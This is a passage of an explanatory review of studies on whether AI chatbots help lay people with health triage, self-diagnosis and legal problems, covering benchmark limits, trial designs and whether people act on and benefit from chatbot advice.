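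Three doctors revised the ten vignettes until they agreed on the best disposition for each. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it named at least one condition on the combined list. They included irrelevant details in every vignette, so participants had to work out what to mention, as they would in real life.

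The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot, one group each for GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which searches the internet before answering. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home. Most used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Each group produced 600 answers, with no more than two from any participant.

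The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the three chatbot groups combined (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). This implies that somewhat under half of the control group's answers named one, compared with less than 34.5% of the chatbot groups' answers. The control group was also more likely to name a "red flag" condition, one of the more serious possibilities.

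The four groups were about equally good at choosing the right level of care (disposition). Overall, 43% of answers were correct, compared with 20% for random guessing. All four groups tended to choose a lower level of care than the doctors had. Yet people who used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models to friends or family for medical purposes.

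### Where the relevant conditions were lost

The models could identify the conditions when they had all the facts. Bean and colleagues gave each model the full vignettes and asked it the same questions. They then searched the participants' conversations for any relevant condition that the model had mentioned:

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
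| Model alone, given the full vignette | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% | 94.9% |
| Model, in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% | 68.6% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

Of 1,000 cases, the models alone would name a relevant condition in 949. In conversation with participants, they would mention one in 686, or 28% fewer. Participants would then name one in fewer than 345, about half as many. The larger loss therefore came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition.

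The second ratio is only approximate, because the 345 cases are not all a subset of the 686. Some participants probably named a condition they already knew about and that the model never mentioned. If that happened in 5% of all cases, participants kept the model's suggestion in only 43% of the conversations that contained one. The error could also go the other way, because some participants may have understood a suggestion without typing it into the answer box. The researchers also used GPT-4o to identify the conditions in each conversation, and it may have counted some that the chatbot mentioned only to rule them out.

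The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct, so it was difficult to tell the good suggestions from the bad ones. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. This was hardly better than picking at random from the models' suggestions, which would have been right about 34% of the time.

The results for Command R+ show that a model's score when tested alone can be a poor guide to how well it helps people. It was the weakest of the three models when given the full vignettes, but it mentioned a relevant condition most often in conversation. Its users still named the fewest relevant conditions in their answers. Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

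### What went wrong in the conversations

To find the causes, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and vignette. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. One participant with the gallstones vignette didn't tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. In seven of these 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in reply to a question from the model.

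The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) attributes about half of the mistakes to user error. This seems harsh, because people without medical training can't be expected to know that the location of a pain matters. Patients also leave out details when they talk to doctors, but doctors are trained to ask for them.

The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the participant supplied more detail. In two others, a model wrote mainly about a phrase that had little to do with the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". Another reply recommended an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number, neither of which would help someone in Britain.

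Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which made it harder for the model to correct them. Two seem to have trusted the model partly because it sounded human, and one of them explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Others handled mistakes well. When Llama 3 misinterpreted kidney stone symptoms, one participant steered the conversation back and reached the right conclusion.

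In one example, two people working from the headache vignette, which describes a subarachnoid haemorrhage (a bleed around the brain), told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

Bean and colleagues present this as opposite advice in response to very similar messages. But only the person who got the correct advice had said that the headache came on suddenly, a typical sign of this kind of bleed, so GPT-4o was responding to a real clinical difference. Its mistake was to recommend rest to the other person without asking how the headache began. The symptoms that person had described could also have meant meningitis, which was on the doctors' list for this vignette.

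### Why exam questions and simulated patients missed the problem

Human trials are slow, so developers often use faster tests before releasing a health chatbot. Bean and colleagues checked whether two of these tests would have predicted the results of their human trial.

The first was MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. The researchers selected 236 questions about the conditions in their vignettes and compared each model's score with the results of the people who had used it. The models usually passed, with scores above 60%, but their scores were largely uncorrelated with users' results. In several cases, a model scored more than 80% on the exam questions about a vignette, while fewer than 20% of its users answered that vignette correctly. An exam question contains all the facts needed to answer it, so it can't test whether a model would detect that one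 was missing.

In the second test, GPT-4o simulated patients with no medical knowledge who had to assess their symptoms with help from one of the three models. It received the vignette and instructions to use everyday language, keep its messages short and avoid inventing symptoms. The researchers ran 300 of these conversations, ten for each combination of model and vignette.

The simulated patients did much better than people, choosing the right disposition 57.3% of the time and naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. They were also far too alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and vignette, either all ten simulated patients chose the right disposition or none did.

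The simulation barely showed which vignettes were hard for people, so a developer who used it to find dangerous cases would have looked at the wrong ones. If it had identified the hard vignettes, it could have been useful even if it was always too optimistic. Among GPT-4o's users, when simulated patients scored ten points higher for disposition on one vignette than on another, people scored only about three points higher. For conditions, simulated and human scores were unrelated.

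### Old models and invented cases

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and companies have since replaced all three models with better ones. According to The Star, OpenAI said its current models are significantly better at health questions and make far fewer errors in potentially urgent situations.

The age of the models matters less for identifying conditions than for choosing dispositions. When given the full vignette, the old models already named a relevant condition in 95% of cases, so greater medical knowledge could raise that figure by only five percentage points. To help people identify conditions better, a newer chatbot would mainly have to ask better questions and make its best suggestion stand out. It may well do both, but a higher exam score wouldn't be evidence that it does.

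Disposition is different, because the models alone were right only 56.3% of the time. A participant who gave GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ every detail and followed its advice exactly would still have been wrong in about 44% of cases. Participants were wrong in about 57%. Most of the shortfall therefore came from the models' own judgment about urgency, and a model with better judgment could reduce it. The scoring also counted going to an emergency department when an urgent GP appointment would do as just as wrong as staying at home with a bleed around the brain, although the researchers reported over- and underestimates separately.

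Using vignettes could have distorted the results in either direction. Participants earned £2.25 and were not in pain, so they had less reason to persist than someone who was ill. A real patient can also press on their abdomen and report where it hurts, while a participant knew only what was on the page. But real patients don't have a tidy written summary of their symptoms, and fear might make it harder for them to describe what is wrong or take in the answer.

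The researchers recorded each participant's education, fluency in English, medical expertise and experience with language models, and tested whether these variables confounded the results. Random assignment makes it unlikely that such differences explain why the control group did better. But everyone in the trial spoke English and was comfortable enough with computers to take part in online research.

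### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

In *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, an article for Gavi, the vaccine alliance, members of the Oxford team reply that studies of triage with newer models suggest the same problems remain. Triage means deciding how urgently someone needs care. The best-known recent triage study is of ChatGPT Health, the consumer health service OpenAI launched in January 2026.

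Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, wrote 60 vignettes and gave ChatGPT Health 16 versions of each. The versions differed in the patient's race and gender, whether the patient faced a barrier to getting care, and whether friends or family had played down the symptoms. For each one, ChatGPT Health had to choose a single letter:

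- A: monitor the problem at home
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks
- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
- D: go to the emergency department now

The instructions told it to rely only on the message and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask questions first.

ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%). All 64 responses were about either a worsening asthma attack, which accounted for 28 of the 33 errors, or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In a separate set of more obvious emergencies, such as stroke and anaphylaxis, ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. Combining the two sets gives an error rate of 17%, but this figure also depends on how many cases of each kind the researchers chose to include.

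In the asthma vignette, a 36-year-old had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. ChatGPT Health often noted that the patient could still speak in full sentences and recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The researchers considered this an emergency because the version with test results showed signs of approaching respiratory failure.

More information didn't always lead to better advice. ChatGPT Health recommended emergency care for ketoacidosis in all 16 responses when it had only the symptoms and history, but recommended less urgent care than needed in five of 16 when it also had the test results. In a vignette about suicidal thoughts, its crisis-support message appeared in all 16 responses when test results were left out and in none when they were included. In borderline cases, the recommendation also shifted in 13% of responses when friends or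 family had played down the symptoms, compared with 3% when they had not.

ChatGPT Health also made the opposite mistake, telling patients to see a doctor in 65% of responses to cases they could safely monitor at home. Without test results, it did so in 61 of 64 responses. These errors are usually less dangerous than sending an asthma patient home, but they could waste many people's time and money and add to clinics' workload.

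OpenAI responded that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, according to Pulse, a British publication for health professionals. In March 2026, researchers in Australia published a reply that seemed to support this objection. They tested five leading models on 17 cases of their own and found that accuracy rose from 63.6% in the exam format to 70.1% with natural patient messages.

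Requiring models to answer with a letter had the largest effect. Under that requirement, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care for the asthma case in none of 25 attempts, and GPT-5.2 in four of 25. Both recommended it in all 25 attempts when they could answer in their own words. Two Claude models answered correctly in every attempt in both formats.

The researchers later repeated the test with the 60 original vignettes, and the overall result reversed. In the revised reply, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, withdraw the general claim that natural conversation rescues performance. They also added the word "only" to the title. Six models, including four of the five from the first test, produced these results:

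| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Correct, all 60 vignettes | Under-triaged, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, in the exam format | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's own style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's own style | One letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

The scoring explains much of why free text looks so much more dangerous in the last column. On the four emergency vignettes, every free-text answer that counted as an error received a C. Many of these answers told the patient to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if a reading was high or they couldn't take one. The scale has no same-day option, so the language models that marked the answers had to choose between "now" and "within 24 to 48 hours", and they had instructions to ignore conditional advice.

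A doctor who read two of these answers without knowing their marks agreed that C was the right label but considered the advice safe and appropriate. So some of the dispute is about how urgent the cases were. Across 15 contested answers, the doctor's own choice of care level matched the official answer only six times. One doctor's opinion can't overturn the official answers, but it does show that people can reasonably disagree about a case whose official answer is a single letter.

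The reply also doesn't rule out a problem with ChatGPT Health, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested several companies' underlying models and had no access to the product itself. All of the models had difficulty with asthma without test results, and even in the original exam format they recommended emergency care in only four of 12 attempts. The 52% figure fairly describes how one product handled two less obvious emergencies in January 2026, but it is a poor estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies in general. Neither study can show what patients would have done.

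In 60% of the free-text answers, the model made urgent care conditional on something it didn't know, such as a blood sugar reading, and 37% of the answers included at least one question for the patient. In real life, the patient could reply and get a firmer recommendation, but could also misread a conditional plan as permission to wait. Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest testing models with scripted patient replies, so that each model can get answers to its questions before it has to decide.

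### How CARE-Bench scores urgency and clarifying questions

Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026), in *CARE-BENCH*, took a step in this direction in August 2026. They reconstructed 500 cases from medical conversations and split each one into up to three rounds, with the patient revealing more each time. After each round, one of four actions is correct:

- ask for more information, with brief safety precautions if necessary
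- recommend self-care or monitoring
- recommend non-urgent professional care
- recommend urgent care, meaning the same day or sooner

Asking a question can therefore be the right response. In one example, a patient said only that they felt dizzy and asked what to do. ChatGPT-5.5 told them to sit down and sip water, listed more than a dozen reasons to call an ambulance and went through common causes. It asked whether the room was spinning and whether they had eaten only at the end. The reply contained good advice, but a dizzy person would struggle to find the questions they needed to answer. The bus driver's chatbot made the same mistake when it listed the useful step ninth.

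The benchmark also avoids one problem in the ChatGPT Health dispute, because its urgent category includes same-day care. But this means it can't distinguish a model that sends someone with a stroke to hospital immediately from one that suggests a clinic appointment that afternoon.

To score a reply, GPT-5.5 reads it without seeing the correct answer and decides which of the four actions it communicates. It also notes whether the reply asks a question, recommends a level of care or contains ambiguous instructions. Hua and colleagues then calculate two shares for each action. Precision is the share of times the model chose the action that were correct, and recall is the share of cases needing the action in which the model chose it. The F1 score combines them:

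F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose 74 rounds call for more information and a model asks for it in 30 rounds, 20 of which are among the 74. Its precision is 67%, its recall is 27% and its F1 score is 38%. The main result, macro-F1, is the average of the F1 scores for the four actions. It gives questions the same weight as urgent care, so a model can't score well by always recommending a doctor.

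Hua and colleagues tested 11 models on 269 rounds, first with only the patient's words and then with a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented. Macro-F1 ranged from 31% to 50% without the instruction and from 47% to 63% with it. Average recall shows where the models went wrong:

| Correct action | Recall without the instruction | Recall with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for more information | 19.0% | 33.5% |
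| Self-care or monitoring | 54.7% | 45.3% |
| Non-urgent care | 47.8% | 73.4% |
| Urgent care | 72.9% | 75.8% |

The models were much better at recognising an emergency than at recognising when they needed more information. When they should have asked a question, their most common mistake was to recommend a non-urgent appointment. This seemingly cautious advice could end the conversation before the patient mentions the symptom that makes the problem urgent, such as the sudden onset in the Oxford headache case.

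A single average also doesn't show how differently models can fail. With the instruction, GPT-5.5 missed only 10% of urgent cases, but it recommended professional care in 57% of the rounds where it wasn't yet needed. Gemini Pro did so in only 15% of those rounds, but failed to recommend it in 64% of the rounds where it was needed. Which model is better depends partly on how much harm a missed case causes compared with an unnecessary appointment, and macro-F1 doesn't account for this.

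The figures for questions may be somewhat too low. The researchers limited replies to 300 tokens, or roughly 225 words, and estimate that this could have affected 14% of the replies generated without the instruction. The limit would most reduce the scores of models that ask their questions at the end. The scoring also relies on GPT-5.5 to pick one main action from each reply, and replies often contain several. When two people checked a sample of 120 replies, one agreed with GPT-5.5's choice 95% of the time and the other 85%. These problems could move the scores by several points, but they probably don't explain why models left out two-thirds of the necessary questions even with the instruction.

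The cases also follow a fixed script, so the patient reveals the same facts in the next round whatever the model asks. A particularly good or confusing question therefore doesn't change the model's score. *ELICITED* (Zhu, Shi and Zhou, 2026) addresses this by testing questioning and judgment separately, using simulated emergency patients created from hospital records. In one test, the model questions the patient, and a separate reader judges the urgency from what the model learned. In the other, every model judges the urgency from the same finished conversation.

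Models that did well on one test did not consistently do well on the other. A developer could therefore pick a model that is excellent at judging complete cases but poor at getting the information missing from incomplete ones. The patients are simulated, though, and the simulated patients in the Oxford trial did not represent real people well.

### Trials with people's own health questions

Several newer trials have tested ways to get more information into the conversation. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues at Google, 2025) introduces Wayfinding AI, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash that asks about a person's situation while updating its best answer so far. In earlier interviews, people valued such questions even when the questions delayed the answer by several turns.

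The researchers then asked 130 people to discuss a health question of their own with both Wayfinding AI and ordinary Gemini, in random order and without knowing which was which. Participants rated Wayfinding AI as more helpful, more relevant, better tailored to them and more efficient, even though it asks more questions. But Wayfinding AI also had a different layout, with the current answer in a separate column, so its questions may not fully explain the higher ratings. The researchers told participants not to act on the information and did not test whether they reached better decisions.

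A Chinese team taught users how to talk to a chatbot instead. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, ran a trial with 2,113 people in 11 provinces. All consulted a chatbot based on GPT-4o mini, but half first had access to video lessons of up to 30 seconds each on subjects such as how to start and end a conversation.

People who had the lessons wrote and received more, with conversations averaging about 1,500 words instead of 1,200. Evaluators who didn't know which group a conversation came from scored the person's awareness of their own health needs at an average of 2.95 with the lessons and 2.34 without, a gain of about half a standard deviation. Users' own ratings of usefulness rose only from 4.09 to 4.21 out of 5. The trial had no group without a chatbot because the areas had too few doctors to provide ordinary care for comparison.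 It therefore shows that brief training can improve these conversations, but not that they were better than using a search engine.

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), also from Google, is the largest recent US trial with newer models. Between November 2025 and May 2026, 802 adults used a chatbot to prepare for a medical appointment. All the chatbots ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The control version had a minimal instruction to answer health questions without giving medical advice. The others followed a set procedure of asking about the person's situation, explaining what to expect, answering questions and suggesting topics to raise with the doctor.

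| Measure | Minimal instruction | Set procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors rated the preparation as comprehensive | 50.6% | 67.2% |
| Doctors rated it as suited to the patient's situation | 90.4% | 98.9% |
| Patients felt prepared | 57.0% | 73.8% |
| Patients felt confident about what to ask | 67.1% | 81.4% |

The versions used the same underlying model, so the gains came from the procedure, not from greater medical knowledge. Asking more questions doesn't seem to have driven people away. About 42% of conversations ended before the preparation was complete, with almost no difference between the versions. This gives some support to the idea that chatbots should interview people before advising them.

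The task in this trial was easier than the Oxford one, since these people already had or wanted an appointment and didn't have to decide how urgent their problem was. The sample was also selective, because most of the 5,960 people randomised never started a conversation, and patients completed the survey after only 460 of the 866 conversations analysed. The doctors reviewed only completed conversations, so their ratings exclude people who gave up.

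Tan and colleagues found no significant correlation between doctors' ratings of how thorough a conversation was and patients' ratings of how ready they felt afterward. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so it is unknown whether patients would have felt just as prepared after writing their own list of questions.

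## Whether people act on advice and gain from it

People may feel ready for a medical appointment and not go, or go and not benefit. They can also understand good advice, be able to follow it and still decide not to. Psychologists have theories about how people make that decision, but studies of chatbots have mostly asked people what they would do or what they remember doing.

### What gives people a reason to act

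The American psychologist Ronald Rogers proposed protection motivation theory in 1975 to explain how people respond to warnings, and later extended it. According to the theory, a person who hears about a danger makes two judgments. One is about the threat, and the other is about the recommended step:

threat = how serious the harm would be + how likely it seems − what the person enjoys about carrying on as before

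coping = how well the step seems to work + how able the person feels to take it − what the step costs

Nobody can fill in these formulas with exact numbers, but they show which beliefs raise or lower motivation. People should be most motivated when both totals are high. Raising only the first can backfire, because someone who is terrified of hackers and believes nothing will stop them has a good reason to avoid thinking about the threat. An alarming tone in a security answer can therefore be unhelpful as well as unpleasant.

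People who feel able to take a step may still be unable to take it. The bus driver probably felt able to type in a code until the provider sent it to his old phone number.

Suppose he has now recovered his account and asks how to keep the thief out. The chatbot tells him to turn on two-step verification, a setting that requires a code as well as a password when someone signs in on a new device. This is correct, and he understands it. He might still not do it, for any of several reasons:

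| Part of the theory | What he might think | What the answer could add |
|---|---|---|
| Seriousness | "It's only email." | Someone who controls your email can often reset the passwords to your other accounts. |
| Likelihood | "They won't come back." | The thief knows your address and has already got hold of your password once. |
| Whether the step works | "They'll find a way round it." | A stolen password will no longer be enough to sign in. |
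| Whether he can take it | "I'm hopeless with settings." | It is one setting. Tell me what is on your screen and I'll take you through it. |
| Cost | "I'll be typing codes all day." | You will usually need a code only on a new device. |

Every addition is true, and none changes the recommended step. A rubric that listed only the technical facts would give most of them no credit. But including all five would turn a one-line answer into a long explanation, and he probably has only one or two of these doubts. The chatbot could ask whether anything is putting him off and respond to that doubt.

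This is a reasonable but untested guess about what would persuade him. The main trials of chatbot advice have not varied these parts one at a time.

### Four measures that are easy to confuse

Researchers use four kinds of evidence about whether people take advice, and reports of their work often treat one as if it were another:

| Measure | Typical evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | A rating of how useful the chatbot was | People can enjoy an answer and ignore it |
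| Intention | Agreement with "I would act on this advice" | Agreeing costs nothing |
| Reported action | A later "yes" to "Did you follow the advice?" | People forget, want to please, or would have done it anyway |
| Observed action | A changed setting, a kept appointment, a court filing | It is hard to collect, and the person might still have done it anyway |

What people report can differ from what they do, even within one study. In *Tailored to you*, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships on five consecutive days. In questionnaires, people whose chatbot remembered earlier sessions did not describe their conversations as more intimate than people whose chatbot remembered nothing. But in the transcripts, the number of personal details they shared rose faster from day to day. This finding is tentative because a language model counted the details and the comparison was not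 planned in advance.

The study also included a small test of observed behaviour. Participants were paid to list uses for a paperclip, with suggestions from an AI assistant, some of which were physically impossible. People who had used a personalised chatbot accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than the others did. This is better evidence about overreliance than people's own reports of whether they rely on AI too much, but the task is very different from a personal decision, such as one about a marriage.

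### Willingness to act on legal advice

The best-known experiments on whether people are willing to follow a chatbot's advice are about law. For *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 short questions about traffic, planning and property law, inspired by real posts on a British Reddit forum. ChatGPT-4o answered all 18, and three UK lawyers each answered the questions in their own field. Each participant, an adult living in the UK, saw nine of the model's answers and nine of the lawyers'. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how much they agreed that they would feel confident acting on the advice.

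In the first experiment, the researchers told half of the 100 participants who had written each answer. In the second, they repeated the version with hidden sources on 78 new people:

| Experiment | People | Source | Model's advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | Hidden | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| 1 | 50 | Named | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| 2 | 78 | Hidden | 7.08 | 6.82 |

When the source was hidden, people were more willing to act on the model's advice, by half a point in the first experiment and a quarter of a point in the second. These differences are modest and both scores were high, so people were fairly willing to act on either set of advice.

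When people were told the source, the gap shrank to 0.12, which could easily be chance. People who knew the source rated the model's advice slightly higher than those who didn't, and rated the lawyers' advice 0.56 higher. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that people may have felt they ought to trust a lawyer. The evidence that naming the source changed the gap is weak, with a p-value of 0.04 and a Bayes factor of 1.6, which means that the data fit a change only 1.6 times as well as no change.

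In the third experiment, 110 other people guessed who had written each answer, on a scale from "definitely" a model to "definitely" a lawyer. Their accuracy, measured as the area under the ROC curve, was 0.59. Given one answer of each kind, they would score the lawyer's as more lawyer-like about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The claim in the paper's subtitle that lay people can tell the two apart is true on average but overstates how well they do it, since someone who relied on that ability to avoid AI advice would often fail.

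The reason people preferred the model's answers is unclear. The model's answers were shorter, averaging 124 words to the lawyers' 170, but a readability formula rated them as harder to read. People may have mistaken difficult language for expertise. They may also have disliked the lawyers' caution. One lawyer, for example, offered a tenant with a dog two possible arguments and called the first "a hard argument to make". There were only three lawyers, so their personal styles could account for much of the difference.

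None of this shows that the advice was good, because the researchers did not check its accuracy. In one case, a council had rejected a metal fence and told the owner to put up a timber one. ChatGPT advised the owner to comply to avoid fines. The lawyer said that a fence within the height limits needs no planning permission and that the rules do not restrict its material or colour, unless the property is listed or in a protected area. If the lawyer was right, an owner who felt confident in ChatGPT's answer might have replaced the fence unnecessarily.

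Being more willing to act on advice can leave people worse off if the advice is wrong more often. Suppose 75 of every 100 people act on a model's advice, which is right 75% of the time, and 70 of every 100 act on a lawyer's, which is right 90% of the time. About 19 of those who follow the model's advice do the wrong thing, compared with seven of those who follow the lawyer's.

### What happens in real legal disputes

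Newer studies have looked at people with disputes of their own. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) analysed 153 Reddit posts from January 2023 to January 2026 in which people described using AI for a real legal problem. In 77% of the posts, the AI had drafted a letter or other document. Only 17.3% mentioned checking the advice independently, for example against another model, an official source or a lawyer, though others may have checked without saying so. In 30 threads, people asked other Reddit users to assess the advice while they could still change course.

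Most of the reported results were good. One landlord waived a fee within minutes of receiving a formal letter that cited the law. Owens and colleagues put the ratio of good outcomes to bad ones at about 20 to 1, but their breakdown by type of opponent implies 53 good outcomes and five bad ones, or about 11 to 1. Both ratios probably reflect who posts more than how well the advice works, since people who lose a case after trusting a chatbot have less reason to post about it.

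People reported a good outcome in 50% of disputes with another person who had no lawyer, but in 26% of disputes with a person who had one. This may be because a letter that only looks like a lawyer's can impress a landlord who has no lawyer, but a lawyer can tell whether its argument is sound.

Court records avoid the problem of selective posting. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, examined about 2.8 million civil cases in US federal courts. The share of plaintiffs representing themselves rose from 11.3% before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to 16.9% afterwards, and was still climbing in 2025. These records show what people did, but the timing alone can't prove that chatbots caused the increase.

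Cohen-Sasson looked for AI's influence more directly by scoring self-represented plaintiffs' complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, for signs of AI writing. The comparison covered complaints written freely rather than on a court's standard form, in two large categories of case. Complaints with strong signs of AI writing cited more legal authorities. Courts dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the rest, and the plaintiffs who filed them were no more likely to win.

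These figures don't establish that AI harmed the plaintiffs, because AI may instead have enabled people to file weak cases that they would otherwise have dropped. Suppose that, of every 100 AI-written complaints, 60 would have reached court anyway and fail at the usual rate of 53.6%. The other 40 exist only because AI made drafting easy, and 72% of them fail. The overall failure rate is then 61%, even though AI hasn't damaged any of the cases. Some of the 40 people who filed because of AI gain something, while the rest lose their time and perhaps a filing fee.

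The measure is also weak because nobody asked the plaintiffs whether they had used AI, and it would probably miss someone who used it only to plan a case. The records also concern federal lawsuits, which are much harder to win without a lawyer than an argument over a landlord's fee. Still, they are evidence against the idea that a more professional-looking document leads to a better result.

The quality of the advice remains a serious problem in newer models. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 chatbots released between 2023 and 2026 on 65 scenarios built from court cases about people who had given legal help without a licence. In 58.4% of responses, the chatbot did something that courts reserve for lawyers, such as applying the law to the user's own situation. Newer models did this more often and were less likely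 to suggest seeing a lawyer.

A tenant facing eviction needs more than general information, so chatbots are not wrong to give specific advice. But four lawyers who each read ten of the conversations found incomplete, misleading and sometimes dangerous advice. They were especially concerned that the chatbots failed to ask for essential facts. Some suggestions in immigration cases could have drawn the attention of officials who might deport the user. Escher and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether people with legal problems are better off using chatbots than getting no help at all.

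### The UK trial of personal advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial to follow people after a conversation. The trial concerned everyday problems and included 2,302 adults who were broadly representative of the UK population. Most of the team worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

In July 2025, participants chose one of three areas, health, careers or relationships, and answered questions about it. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of nine groups for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Eight of the groups discussed a personal problem. They covered every combination of three choices in the chatbot's instructions, a design known as 2 × 2 × 2:

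| What varied | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | A brief instruction to keep the user safe | A long list of good practice, such as checking for risks and referring to experts |
| Type of advice | Any helpful advice, in the manner of a good friend | Specific, actionable advice, in the manner of a counsellor or doctor |
| Personal information | Only the user's answer about the chosen problem | Also their demographics, questionnaire results and other answers |

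The ninth group, the control, talked to GPT-4o about a hobby or interest. A separate model screened every message for harmful advice, and GPT-4o replaced any that were flagged. On later review, 0.09% of messages were potentially harmful, and without the filter about 1% of participants would have seen one. The trial therefore tested a somewhat safer chatbot than the one available to the public.

Two to three weeks later, 95% of participants returned and said whether they had followed the advice:

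| Group | Said they had followed the advice |
|---|---|
| Hobby conversation | 59.5% |
| Personal advice, all eight groups | 75.6% |
| Personal advice, without the extra personal information | 73.6% |
| Personal advice, with the extra personal information | 77.7% |

Neither the safety instructions nor the actionable ones made a clear difference. People who said straight after the conversation that they intended to follow the advice were the most likely to report later that they had. Stated intention is therefore of some use in predicting reported action, though the same person gave both answers.

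People were not much more cautious when more was at risk. Among those with the most severe problems, 62% reported following the advice. The rate stayed above 60% when the advice was hard to reverse, time-consuming or likely to have large consequences. People may trust chatbots too readily, or they may have thought about a serious problem for months before the chatbot suggested what they were already inclined to do.

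### Little sign of a lasting benefit

Luettgau and colleagues measured well-being by combining standard questionnaires on mood, anxiety, sleep, work and social life into one score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than people who had discussed a hobby, which is unsurprising because problems are less pleasant to talk about. At the follow-up, the difference was −0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.04. If these units are roughly standard deviations, as is usual for such scores, the trial rules out all but a very small average benefit over the hobby conversation.

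However, a small average effect can hide a larger benefit to a few people. In the advice groups, 16 more people in every 100 reported following advice. If only those 16 gained anything, and each gained a quarter of a standard deviation, the average would rise by 0.04 standard deviations, the upper limit of the interval. A measure of general well-being can also miss specific benefits. Someone who asks for a pay rise, or books a test for a worrying symptom, may have gained something important without sleeping better two weeks later.

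Everyone talked to a chatbot, so the comparison can't show whether either conversation was better than none. Well-being returned to roughly its starting level in both groups, which suggests any effect was small.

People who said they had followed the advice improved more than those who said they hadn't. The difference was, if anything, larger in the hobby group, at 0.17 compared with 0.11. Following a chatbot's suggestion about photography is unlikely to help someone more than following its suggestion about their health, so a better explanation is that people who felt energetic enough to try things were already starting to feel better.

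The researchers also checked whether individuals got worse. About 6% to 8% of people in each group either moved into the range that suggests depression or anxiety or worsened by a meaningful amount, and the rates were very similar whether they discussed a problem or a hobby. This is reassuring about a single conversation, but the trial did not cover people who consult a chatbot every night during a crisis.

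### What the hobby group reveals about self-report

In the hobby group, 59.5% of people later said they had followed the chatbot's advice, even though they hadn't asked for help with a problem. Their reports may be accurate, since about 40% of the chatbot's messages in hobby conversations contained a suggestion, such as a game to try.

But people can truthfully answer yes to "Did you follow the advice?" even if the advice had no influence on them. Suppose a chatbot makes ten suggestions, and a person has an independent 10% chance of doing each one anyway. The chance that they would have done at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, so most people could report following some of the advice.

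So these results don't show that GPT-4o changed the behaviour of three-quarters of the people it advised. The 16-percentage-point difference from the hobby group doesn't measure the effect of the advice either, because the groups received different suggestions and were therefore answering questions about different things.

A better test would compare particular actions in both groups. If the chatbot advised people with sleep problems to stop drinking coffee after lunch, researchers could ask everyone with sleep problems whether they had stopped, including those who had talked about railways. The difference between the groups would show how much the advice had changed what people did. For some actions, researchers could also check a record, such as a booked appointment or an updated security setting.

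### Why the actionable prompt may have failed

The trial is weak evidence that making advice more actionable doesn't lead more people to follow it, because the two versions of the chatbot may not have given very different advice. The result would be important if it held up, since much of the effort to improve chatbot answers is based on the assumption that people are more likely to follow actionable advice.

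Luettgau and colleagues checked this by having a language model count the share of chatbot messages that contained advice. The actionable instructions raised this share by only two percentage points. The share was about 40% in the hobby group and 52 points higher, or about 90%, in the personal-advice groups. Nearly every message about a personal problem already contained advice, so there was little room for more.

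GPT-4o apparently gave plenty of suggestions whether or not anyone asked it to be specific. Instructions to give actionable advice made its messages about 42 words longer. The extra words may have made the suggestions more concrete, but counting suggestions would not show this, because "try to relax" and "put your phone in another room at ten o'clock" each count as one.

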